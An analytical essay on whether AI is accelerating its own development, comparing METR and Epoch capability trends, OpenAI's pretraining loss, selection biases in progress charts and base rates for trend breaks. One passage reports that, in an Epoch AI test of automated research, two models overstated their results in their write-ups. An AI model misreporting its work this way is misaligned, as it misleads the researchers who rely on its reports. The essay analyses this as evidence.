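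When a measurement shows something that a model gave such a low probability, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a speed-up this large a 4% probability, and METR's findings are nine times as likely if the speed-up is that large as if it isn't. The forecaster should raise the probability to 27%, which is a big change but still leaves the large speed-up less likely than not. Lifland and colleagues changed their view much more, and concluded that their model had been too slow. If they are right, the evidence favours the fast scenario but also gives less reason to trust the model's later predictions.

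### A speed-up that arrived late

The most detailed rival explanation comes from a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, who separated the ECI scores by developer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) and found that the industry's 2024 trend break came from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models, and it led the field for a while, so its trend became the industry's. Anthropic's scores show no break in 2024 but began to rise roughly twice as fast in late 2025. That change is visible in the public ECI without any unreleased models.

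If AI had started to speed up research on top of the gains from reasoning, one might expect the frontier's rate of progress to have doubled twice. According to nostalgebraist, each company's rate has doubled only once, at different times. The simplest explanation is that both doublings came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic adopted it later.

Scores that Anthropic published in December give this some support. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists AECI values for several models with about equally good pretraining, so most of the difference between them must come from later training. OpenAI's scores rose from 127 with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 149 with o3 eleven months later, about 24 points a year. Anthropic's rose from 130 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 140 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet eight months later, about 15 points a year. OpenAI was therefore gaining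 much more from later training at the time, and Anthropic had room to catch up. Two models per company give only a crude trend, but it points in the direction nostalgebraist's account requires.

METR's account partly overlaps with this one. METR also thinks that something other than AI helped to start the acceleration in late 2025, and its 80% figure applies only to the pace a year later. The accounts differ over 2026. On METR's account, the original causes must have faded while AI's contribution grew by a similar amount, because the AECI trend that METR fitted is one straight line from October 2025 onwards. That would be a coincidence, but not an absurd one, since gains from a new training method do run out and AI's help has surely grown. The reinforcement learning account needs no such coincidence as long as the gains from reinforcement learning have not yet run out. The public evidence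 isn't enough to decide between the two accounts, and Anthropic has redacted METR's reasons for preferring its own.

### Larger models and more people

Another possible explanation is that Claude Mythos Preview belongs to a larger class of models than Anthropic's earlier Opus line. Moving to a bigger model gives a company a jump in ability, after which progress could continue at the old rate from a higher level. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump of this kind, but argues that the unreleased ones are not. dprkay, who redrew the chart in several ways, prefers a combination in which Mythos brought a substantial jump and the slope also rose to about 1.6 times its earlier value.

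METR's finding on compute suggests that model size isn't the whole explanation. If training compute grew no faster than before, an unusual burst of spending can't have produced a larger model. dprkay finds this puzzling because Mythos Preview was so much better than Claude Opus 4.7. Mythos may have used as much compute as the long-run trend predicted, while the Opus models around it used less. A trend line through all of them would then make Mythos look like the result of a sudden improvement in research.

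The number of researchers also matters. dprkay guesses that it has been growing by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year, and notes that two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, one of whom called it the biggest factor. But steady hiring was already part of the old trend, so hiring can explain an acceleration only if the company began hiring faster or hired much better people.

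Mythos Preview can't have caused an acceleration that began in October 2025, because an AI can improve only the models that its users train after they get it. Researchers also need time to learn to use it well, and dprkay expects improvements to pretraining to take perhaps three to six months longer to show than improvements to later training. If AI assistance was responsible from the start, it must have come from earlier and much weaker models, and METR attributes part of the acceleration in those months to other causes.

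### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, its record of pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5. During pretraining a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

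*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, a model with GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 typically gave the right token a probability of 40.5%. A year at the old rate would raise that to 41.4%, and a year at the new rate would raise it to 47.3%.

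The multiple depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's full range as four to ten. Even the lowest value is a larger change than METR found at Anthropic. The standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and data, would have predicted a slowdown.

The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that a backlog explains most of the recent speedup. OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. A new base model, internally named Spud, then appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company had solved its pretraining problems, it could also use computing power that had accumulated in the meantime.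 Outsiders estimate that a large training run takes three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would leave enough time for another. In gw's view, any claim that AI is driving progress has to explain the speedup better than this backlog does.

A backlog would exaggerate the bend by making progress look too slow in the earlier years and too fast in the recent months. At METR's fitted rates, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the following nine months. The total decline averages nearly 0.05 a year over the four years. The recent rate is about three times this average, so a backlog would account for more than half of the apparent acceleration, leaving the rest to be explained.

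Anthropic's figures also suggest that AI assistance was not the main cause of the bend in the loss curves. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though the change was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. One would expect this pattern if OpenAI had stalled and Anthropic had not. The companies measured loss on different text, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. But the clearer bend is at OpenAI, which would be odd if AI assistance were the main cause, because the best evidence of AI speeding up research comes from Anthropic.

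Loss also leaves out much of what makes recent models capable. It describes the model before reinforcement learning, which, according to Kaplan, greatly improved ability with almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, although their capability scores are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, at about 0.876, but scored 137 to o3's 149.

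Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index, the MCI, shows a trend break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. On December 5, three METR researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a note that, according to Techkoll, had less review than METR's usual research. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use a long output, for example to reason through a problem before answering. Benchmark scores depend on both abilities, but loss measures only the first. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly at using long outputs for a while, and then mainly at predicting text.

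If so, the source of the gains changed, but the total kept rising at about the same rate. OpenAI's loss curve would then be weak evidence for the fast scenario. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also expects the largest effects to come later. According to Lorica, he thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027.

### Google, and direct tests of AI as a researcher

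Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. This matters because if AI agents are what sped up Anthropic, other companies with good agents should be speeding up too. Google DeepMind's internal capability index rose at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

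The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements could be true if the effect grew quickly in the autumn, or if the lab had come to need AI's help to keep the index rising at its old rate. The October statement deserves more weight until Google publishes something newer, because it refers to a measured index, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave his own judgement without a number.

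Google's and METR's results can both be correct, because Anthropic may have better agents or use them more, and one company can speed up before the rest. Google's result does make it less likely that any AI-driven speed-up extends across the industry. But AI 2027's prediction is about the leading company, which somewhat helps the scenario's defenders.

Tests that ask AI to do research give mixed results too. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are hard to interpret. Kirgis and colleagues,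 in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is much more favourable to AI. It measures research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them so that differences in programming skill could not affect the result. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power. AI's efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so it would have matched the best human attempts only around June 2026.

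These results are compatible if choosing the next experiment on a defined problem is easier than finding a new idea. The TasteVal and Epoch AI tasks both had a goal and a way to measure progress towards it, but success on the Epoch AI task also depended on inventing something new, and the models fell far short. An AI with these strengths and weaknesses could greatly speed up routine research while people still supplied most of the new methods.

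That fits a real but limited speed-up better than a tenfold uplift to everything researchers do. However, Anthropic's staff have an advantage over the models in these tests because they can supply the ideas themselves and hand over the rest. Their internal models are also stronger than the ones Epoch AI tested.

### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations all match the past year, since each was fitted to it, but they predict different paths for the AECI over the next one. The figures below use the earlier rate of about 15 points a year as a baseline. For the feedback loop, the pace is assumed to climb evenly from 1.9 to 2.9 times that rate.

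| Explanation | Expected rise in Anthropic's AECI over the next year |
|---|---|
| A single jump from a larger model | About 15 points |
| Reasoning training that arrived late | About 29 points, or fewer as its gains run out |
| AI speeding up its own development | About 37 points, with most of the extra gain in the second half |

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up its own development would therefore be a second increase in slope at Anthropic, without faster growth in compute or staff. A late start on reasoning training could explain only one increase. Such training may also have little room left to grow, since dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning already uses too much of the training compute for its share to double again. If the slope rose further while that share stayed level, AI assistance would be the obvious remaining cause.

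No single release will show this. After six months, the last two paths in the table differ by only about two points. On METR's chart, two unreleased models differ by nearly that much, 1.6 to 1.7 points, from the public models with the same dates, and dprkay takes these to be versions of the same pretrained models. After a year, the paths differ by seven to eight points, which could show up across several models.

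Comparing companies is a second test, and it may give results sooner. If agents are the cause, Google's steady index should bend upwards within months of its researchers getting agents as good as Anthropic's, whether or not its training methods change. If OpenAI is instead working through a backlog of ideas, the fall in its loss should slow towards 0.05 a year once those ideas are in use. A fall of 0.156 a year that continued through 2027 would be very hard to explain with two years of delayed work.

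A company could measure AI's contribution more directly with an experiment, instead of inferring it from trend lines. It could withhold its newest model from randomly chosen research teams for a few months, give them the same computing power as the others, and compare how much each group improved the company's training methods. This would be expensive, and some programmers in METR's studies haven't wanted to work without AI. Publishing the evidence that Anthropic redacted would cost less, but it would show only how strong METR's reasons were for a guess that METR itself calls uncertain.

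## Which models and measures should count?

METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models instead of only Anthropic's. Every progress chart depends on similar choices about which models, time period and tasks to include. Someone who makes these choices after seeing a release can often use real data to support either side.

### Counting only record-setters

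Epoch AI and METR have usually plotted only the models that beat all earlier ones. This is a natural way to track the frontier, but it favours lucky measurements. Suppose five companies release equally able models, and a test measures each with a random error of 0.45 on a natural-log scale. A typical error then makes a time horizon about 1.6 times too long or too short. The highest of five random draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, so the apparent winner is overrated by a factor of:

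e^(1.16 × 0.45) ≈ 1.7

If all five models have a true horizon of four hours, the chart will show a record of nearly seven hours. It will usually omit most of the other models, so readers will see no sign that the leader was lucky. Errors that affect all five models equally don't change which one ranks first. If these shared errors make up half of the error variance, the record falls to about 1.45 times the true horizon.

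If every measurement is too high by the same factor, the whole line on a logarithmic chart is higher, but its slope is unchanged. The slope becomes too steep only if the exaggeration grows, which happens when more companies compete closely or measurements get noisier.

| Equally able models | Exaggeration of the best, error of 0.45 | Exaggeration of the best, error of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
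| 5 | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 10 | 2.0 times | 2.7 times |

If the number of close rivals grew from two to ten over two years and the error stayed at 0.45, a true doubling time of seven months would look like 5.9 months.

Measurements have become noisier. METR's published intervals imply an error of about 0.36 for GPT-5 and 0.65 for Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later. If five equally capable models had competed on each date, the exaggeration in the record-holder's result would have grown from 1.5 to 2.1 times, and a seven-month doubling time would have looked like four and a half months. These figures are close to an upper limit, because METR's errors are partly shared between models and the leader did not have four equals each time. But the effect is large enough to matter in a comparison of only two record-holders.

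A chart of records also leaves out disappointing releases. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend of earlier models, and Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, about one point above that trend. Opus 4.7 would not appear on the chart because it did not beat Mythos Preview, although it is evidence against a general speed-up. One of Epoch AI's alternatives avoids this by including every main numbered release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

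### When companies release more often

A company can also seem to speed up by releasing the same progress in smaller pieces. Suppose its models improve steadily by 12 points a year. It releases one model at the start of the first year, then one a month from the start of the second year.

| | Average score in year 1 | Average score in year 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's true ability | 6 | 18 | 12 |
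| Best model released so far | 0 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

The best available model seems to have improved almost 50% faster than the company did. In the third year the gain returns to 12, so the schedule change looks like a burst of progress followed by a slowdown.

Epoch AI corrects for this with daily interpolation, which draws a straight line between each record and the next and takes a value for every day. In the example, those values match the company's true ability, and the gain is 12 points in both years. The method also gives each quarter equal weight in the fit, whereas counting every model once would give a quarter with six releases six times the influence of a quarter with one. The trend break that Epoch AI found in 2024 remained after this correction.

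Interpolation fills in the days between one record and the next, so it can't cover the weeks since the latest record, which limits its use for judging a new release. It also doesn't correct for lucky records, because its lines pass through them.

### Where the trend is split

A claim of acceleration compares a recent period with an earlier one, and someone has to choose the date that separates them. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic split its AECI trend at three different models and divided the later slope by the earlier one. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method and its results, gives these figures:

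| Model at which the trend is split | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The largest ratio is the least reliable. Only about two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so an error of two points in Mythos's score would change the later slope by about 12 points a year. Mythos's score was also unusually uncertain because most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for it. Anthropic accepted that the trend had bent upwards but attributed this to advances by human researchers.

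METR's November chart has more models, but the apparent break still depends on which ones it includes. Mowshowitz notes that adding the newer internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

dprkay redrew the chart using public models only, Opus models only, and the largest family available at each time, meaning Opus and then Mythos. The version that allows a jump at Mythos puts the later slope at 1.63 times the earlier one. If the slope instead changes ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which gives researchers time to benefit from the model, the ratio is 1.69.

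Leaving out Mythos makes recent progress look faster. The remaining models, mostly from the Opus line, have recently improved by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two rates can't both last, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suggests that Opus is catching up because Anthropic is now distilling Mythos, which means training smaller models on its output. If so, the steep Opus trend would be temporary. This explains only part of the pattern, though, since Claude Opus 5.5 is already close to the Mythos line.

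The charts give good evidence that Anthropic's scores rose unusually fast after late 2025, but weaker evidence of a lasting doubling in the rate of progress. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached double that old rate. The margins of error are wide enough that even this pattern could be noise.

### Did Mythos Preview mark an acceleration?

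In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* examined the period around Mythos Preview. The model represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but outside estimates using Epoch AI's index put it roughly on the existing trend.

Todd thought the two indices might weight programming and mathematics differently. A reader pointed out that the outside estimates were Anthropic's own scores, converted to Epoch AI's scale to allow comparison with models from OpenAI and Google. The disagreement was therefore largely about which models Mythos was compared with. It was far ahead of the trend for Anthropic's earlier models, but about on the trend for the best models in the industry.

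Todd considered four explanations. The result could be a fluke, or a company that had been behind could be catching up. Anthropic could have done an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large, and a company can't keep increasing size at that rate. The fourth explanation was that models were learning general skills such as planning and correcting their own errors. An AI with these skills for tasks lasting weeks might soon manage tasks lasting months, so progress on long tasks would keep accelerating. A reader objected that junior programmers who can complete a feature over several weeks don't automatically become able to guide a large project for a year.

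Only the last explanation, that AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, describes the feedback loop in the fast scenario. Todd doubted it because the AI that could have helped to build Mythos was too weak. Anthropic's staff estimated that Opus 4.6 sped up their work by a median factor of 2, and such self-reports tend to be too high. Even for Mythos, Greenblatt estimated a factor of about 1.6, which Todd reckoned would raise the overall pace of progress to only about 1.2 times normal. Making six months of progress in two would require three times the normal pace.

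He thought the first two explanations were the most plausible. Since then, Anthropic's scores have kept climbing, which makes a pure fluke less likely. METR's finding that training compute had not grown faster also weakens the second explanation, at least for the year as a whole.

Todd's revenue figures show how two companies' combined growth can speed up even when neither company's growth does. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If one company's revenue always grows 3.5-fold a year, another's always grows tenfold, and the first starts ten times as large, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. The combined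 rate rises because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total.

A chart of the best model from any company has the same weakness, because the lead can pass to a company that was already improving faster. nostalgebraist avoided this problem by drawing a separate line for each developer.

### One model, several time horizons

The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of models. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt looked at software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He estimated that AI's 50% time horizon was about 20 times as long on these tasks as on METR's; he had expected 4 times. He thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, horizons were a half to a third as long as on METR's.

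Applied to the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, these factors give very different headlines.

| Kind of task | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Random internal tasks at AI companies | 4 to 6 hours |
| METR's tasks | 12 hours |
| Software that is easy to check and needs few new ideas | 240 hours, or six working weeks |

The longest horizon is 40 to 60 times the shortest, or between five and six doublings. That is about two years of progress even if horizons double every four months. Comparing last year's figure from one row with this year's from another can therefore make progress look several times faster or slower than it was.

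Greenblatt attributes the gap mainly to the AI's ability to check its own work. It can write tests, try a change, see what fails and try again, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. He gave agents two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years. The agents produced what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low. On a hard AI research task, they made at most a little more than a week's progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

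Greenblatt raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, partly because of these results. But he did not treat a time horizon of months on easy-to-check software tasks as a horizon of months in AI research. Some research is easy to check, such as writing faster versions of a program whose correct behaviour is known, but most of it needs expensive experiments or good judgement. A headline figure based on the easiest tasks therefore exaggerates how close AI is to replacing researchers, while a figure based on messy internal work can understate how much AI could already speed up the research that suits it.

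Comparisons with real work also depend on which models are compared. Naam's 133-fold gap between benchmark and workplace horizons at OpenAI relied on an estimate for the best model available in September. When he compared estimates for the same model, the gap fell to 33-fold, and Google's fell from 177-fold to 41-fold. Both gaps are still much larger than Greenblatt's factor of two or three. But Naam measured horizons at 80% success and Greenblatt at 50%, and they used different workplace data from different months, so their figures don't directly contradict each other.

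### How few tasks a trend can rest on

For much of 2025, the best models had time horizons of between one and four hours. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range, so a few results could shift a model's estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, and those failures pulled the fitted curve down.

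By a rough calculation, training could move such a chart by several months. The range from one to four hours covers two doublings, so 14 tasks give about seven per doubling. If horizons double every seven months, each additional task solved corresponds to about a month of progress. A company that improved its models on four of these tasks could appear four months further ahead. The true figure would vary because METR's fitted curve spreads the effect of each task more widely.

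METR had published descriptions of its tasks, and many involved cybersecurity or machine learning, where companies were already trying to improve their models for commercial reasons. Without cheating, a company could train its models on similar problems, which would raise their scores on METR's chart by more than it raised their general ability.

There is weaker evidence that models benefit from having seen the tasks themselves. About 15% of the later suite is public, and METR (2026) found that removing those tasks usually made little difference to 50% horizons. Opus 4.6 was the exception. METR traced the drop in its horizon to high scores on one set of machine-learning problems, and thought those scores looked legitimate.

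The full suite is also less varied than its size suggests. Nguyen and Fithian count 228 tasks in 79 families, and an AI that can do one task in a family can often do the others. METR (2026) acknowledges that it mostly designs tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within one or two years. It tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and AI, but the tasks could still favour the kinds of work in which models are about to improve.

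The same note describes work for which the time a person needs is a poor guide to whether a model will succeed. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not predict a model's success.

The doubling time changed little when ErnestScribbler varied the human times, but changing the tasks affected it more. When METR introduced its larger task suite in January 2026, its estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied annual growth from about 10-fold to 17-fold.

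There is also no neutral scale for deciding whether a release was a leap. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. For example, a rise from 90% to 95% on a benchmark is a gain of five points, but it also halves the number of errors. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither establishes how much more capable the model has become.

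### Models that outsiders can't see

Public releases are only a sample of what companies build. They omit stronger internal models, failed training runs and models whose launch is late.

Unreleased models always make the public frontier look weaker than the true one, but they distort how fast it appears to move only when the delay before release changes. Suppose a company makes steady progress for a year while its release delay grows from one month to four. Outsiders will see nine months of progress in that year, whereas they would see fifteen months of progress if the delay shrank from four months to one.

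Adding internal models to a chart can create a bias if they appear only in the recent part, because the earlier part then shows only what was publicly available. At Anthropic, the gap between internal and public models with the same dates was up to 1.7 points. Adding that much at the end of a year in which scores rose by 15 points would make progress look about 11% faster, which is far too small an effect to produce METR's estimate of 1.9.

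Failed runs are harder to account for because companies rarely disclose them. If a company trains several models and releases only the best, its public record has the same bias as a chart of record-setting models. But a failed or delayed run can also make progress look slower, since outsiders see only a longer gap between releases. The next model may then include two generations of improvements, making progress appear to speed up.

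The missing models could therefore favour either side, and an observer can't assume that they support the fast scenario.

### Rules to fix before a release

An observer can avoid many of these problems by writing down the choices before the next model comes out. Todd did part of this in the spring, when he listed Mythos's 80% horizon and the ECI scores of the next one or two big releases among the results to watch. A fuller set of rules might look like this.

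| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Models | Include every main numbered release from named companies, including disappointing ones |
| Dates | Use public release dates throughout, or completion dates throughout |
| Measure | Name the benchmark, its version, the success rate and the scale |
| Period | Fix the start date and the possible break, and report the result for neighbouring dates too |
| Unreleased models | Include them both before and after the break, or leave them out |
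| Missing results | List models that nobody has tested and launches that have missed their deadline |

Strict rules become a problem when a test can no longer separate the best models. This had happened to METR's suite by 2026, and an observer who had promised to use only that version of the suite would have seen a plateau caused by the test. Experts must sometimes drop a saturated benchmark after the fact, and they may not know in advance what should replace it. Kinniment and colleagues had good reason to add much longer tasks in November, regardless of how those tasks affected the trend.

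The rules can allow for this by stating when a test counts as saturated, for example when it can no longer put an upper limit on a model's ability. Whoever replaces the test should run the old and new versions on some of the same models and publish both results. METR did this in January. It acknowledged that it had changed the tasks without strict selection criteria. But because it reported both results, readers could see that the fall in doubling time from 109 days to 89 came from the new suite rather than new models.

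A forecast tied to the old test is harder to judge. If its scores can't be reliably converted to the new test, the observer should record the forecast as unresolved rather than as a success or failure.

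## How often do trends break, and how often are such forecasts right?

The starting odds in Bayes' rule should come largely from base rates, but a base rate depends on which past cases count as comparable (the reference-class problem). AI 2027 predicts that a steady trend will bend upwards, so one could ask how often steady trends do that. Because it is also a dated forecast of abrupt change in AI, one could instead ask how often technologies change abruptly, or how often dated AI forecasts have been right. These comparisons put the probability of a sudden speed-up within two years between 0.2% and about 20%.

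### Six years on one trend

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a run will continue from nothing but its length. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is:

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With the added numbers, six successes in six trials give an estimate of 7/8 rather than 100%. In 2025, METR's time horizons appeared to have doubled every seven months for six years. If each year is a trial, the trend has a 7/8 chance of lasting another year and a (7/8)², or 77%, chance of lasting two. The chance of a break within two years is therefore about 23%. If upward and downward breaks are equally likely, the chance of an upward one is about 12%. Greenblatt's 6% for Anthropic's prediction of extremely powerful AI by early 2027 is below that upper limit.

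Squaring 7/8 is slightly wrong, because a seventh year on trend would be evidence that the trend is stable. The corrected calculation is 7/8 × 8/9, which lowers the chances to 22% and 11%. The choice of unit also makes little difference, since counting 72 months instead of six years gives a 25% chance of a break.

Other assumptions matter more. The rule treats a break as equally likely in every year and leaves out everything known about its possible causes, such as spending on chips. It also assumes that upward and downward breaks are equally likely, which is doubtful. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra gives a reason to expect upward breaks. A one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to divide, but a month-long software project can usually be split into smaller pieces. An AI that reliably completed two-week tasks might therefore manage many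 projects of any length, and its time horizon would rise sharply even if AI research went no faster.

The curve did bend upwards. At one doubling every seven months, GPT-5's horizon of 3 hours would have grown to about 11 hours by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached 40. But the bend probably began in 2024, within the six years that the calculation counts as steady. Counting one of those years as a break doubles the chance of another in the following year, from 1/8 to (1 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2), or 25%. Over two years, the chance of a break becomes 42%, and the chance of an upward break 21%. In early 2025 nobody could tell with confidence whether the six years included a break.

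All these figures are too high as estimates for the fast scenario itself, because a single upward break makes the trend line steeper only once, while the scenario requires the slope to keep rising.

### Jumps in older technologies

A much larger class is technological progress in general. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which a team including Kokotajlo expanded up to 2020, examines 38 trends, from the length of bridges to the power of explosives. It measures a jump by how many years earlier it came than the previous trend predicted. If a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at the old rate, so it came 95 years early.

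The researchers found 88 jumps of ten years or more. Only 14 were both large, meaning at least 100 years, and robust, meaning the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new record departed from it. Ten events caused those 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. AI Impacts treats 32% as a loose upper limit because it picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere found a big discontinuity in 12 of a separate sample of 50 technologies. Sempere supposed that a stricter investigation would confirm a third of those 12, or 8% of the sample.

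The 32% figure is based on the part of each trend's history that AI Impacts examined, which ranged from a few years to several thousand. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which implies about a 0.2% chance of one in any two-year period.

This is a poor base rate for AI because AI progress is already fast, so a jump worth years of progress has to be enormous. With seven-month doublings, a ten-year jump would multiply the time horizon about 145,000 times. Even if Claude Mythos Preview packed eight months of progress into two, it came only six months early, a twentieth of the smallest jump that AI Impacts counted. The study includes two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition errors, and found no ten-year jump in either, even from AlexNet, the 2012 program that helped start the boom in neural networks.

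Lasting changes of slope are a closer match for what the fast scenario predicts. AI Impacts was not counting them but noted several.

| Trend | Earlier rate | Later rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book production in Western Europe, after the printing press | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years | 2.4 |
| Flight airspeed record, from 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 |
| Highest superconducting temperature, from 1987 | 0.41 K a year | 5.7 K a year | 14 |
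| Land speed record, around the first jet-propelled cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 |

METR's doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, a factor of 1.9, which is smaller than any of these. Trends have therefore changed slope several-fold before, but it is unknown how common such changes are because nobody has searched a fair sample of technologies for them.

Some past jumps happened when a steadily improving technology first became able to compete for a record. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liners. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they could not compete on this route until their range reached some 1,600 miles, so years of gradual improvement showed up in the record at once. Grace thinks that people tracking the speed of rockets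 could have foreseen a similar jump in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew.

AI research could have a threshold of this kind. The work that AI can't do limits how much it can speed up research overall. Research could therefore speed up abruptly once AI learned to do the last of that work, even if each of its skills had improved smoothly, so a smooth benchmark curve wouldn't rule out a break.

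### How forecasters have done

In recent years, forecasters have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, though not in every area. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts of 421 people for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
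| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The respondents underestimated revenue even though half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Part of the error came from the questionnaire, which gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. The companies' annualized revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even threefold growth from there, the top of the range that many respondents assumed, would have given only $19.2 billion.

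Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later, so accurate forecasts of next year's benchmarks are a weak reason to trust someone's date for the automation of AI research.

Forecasts made further ahead did worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with exceptional records on questions such as elections and wars. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that level in July 2025. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups also underestimated progress on three benchmarks.

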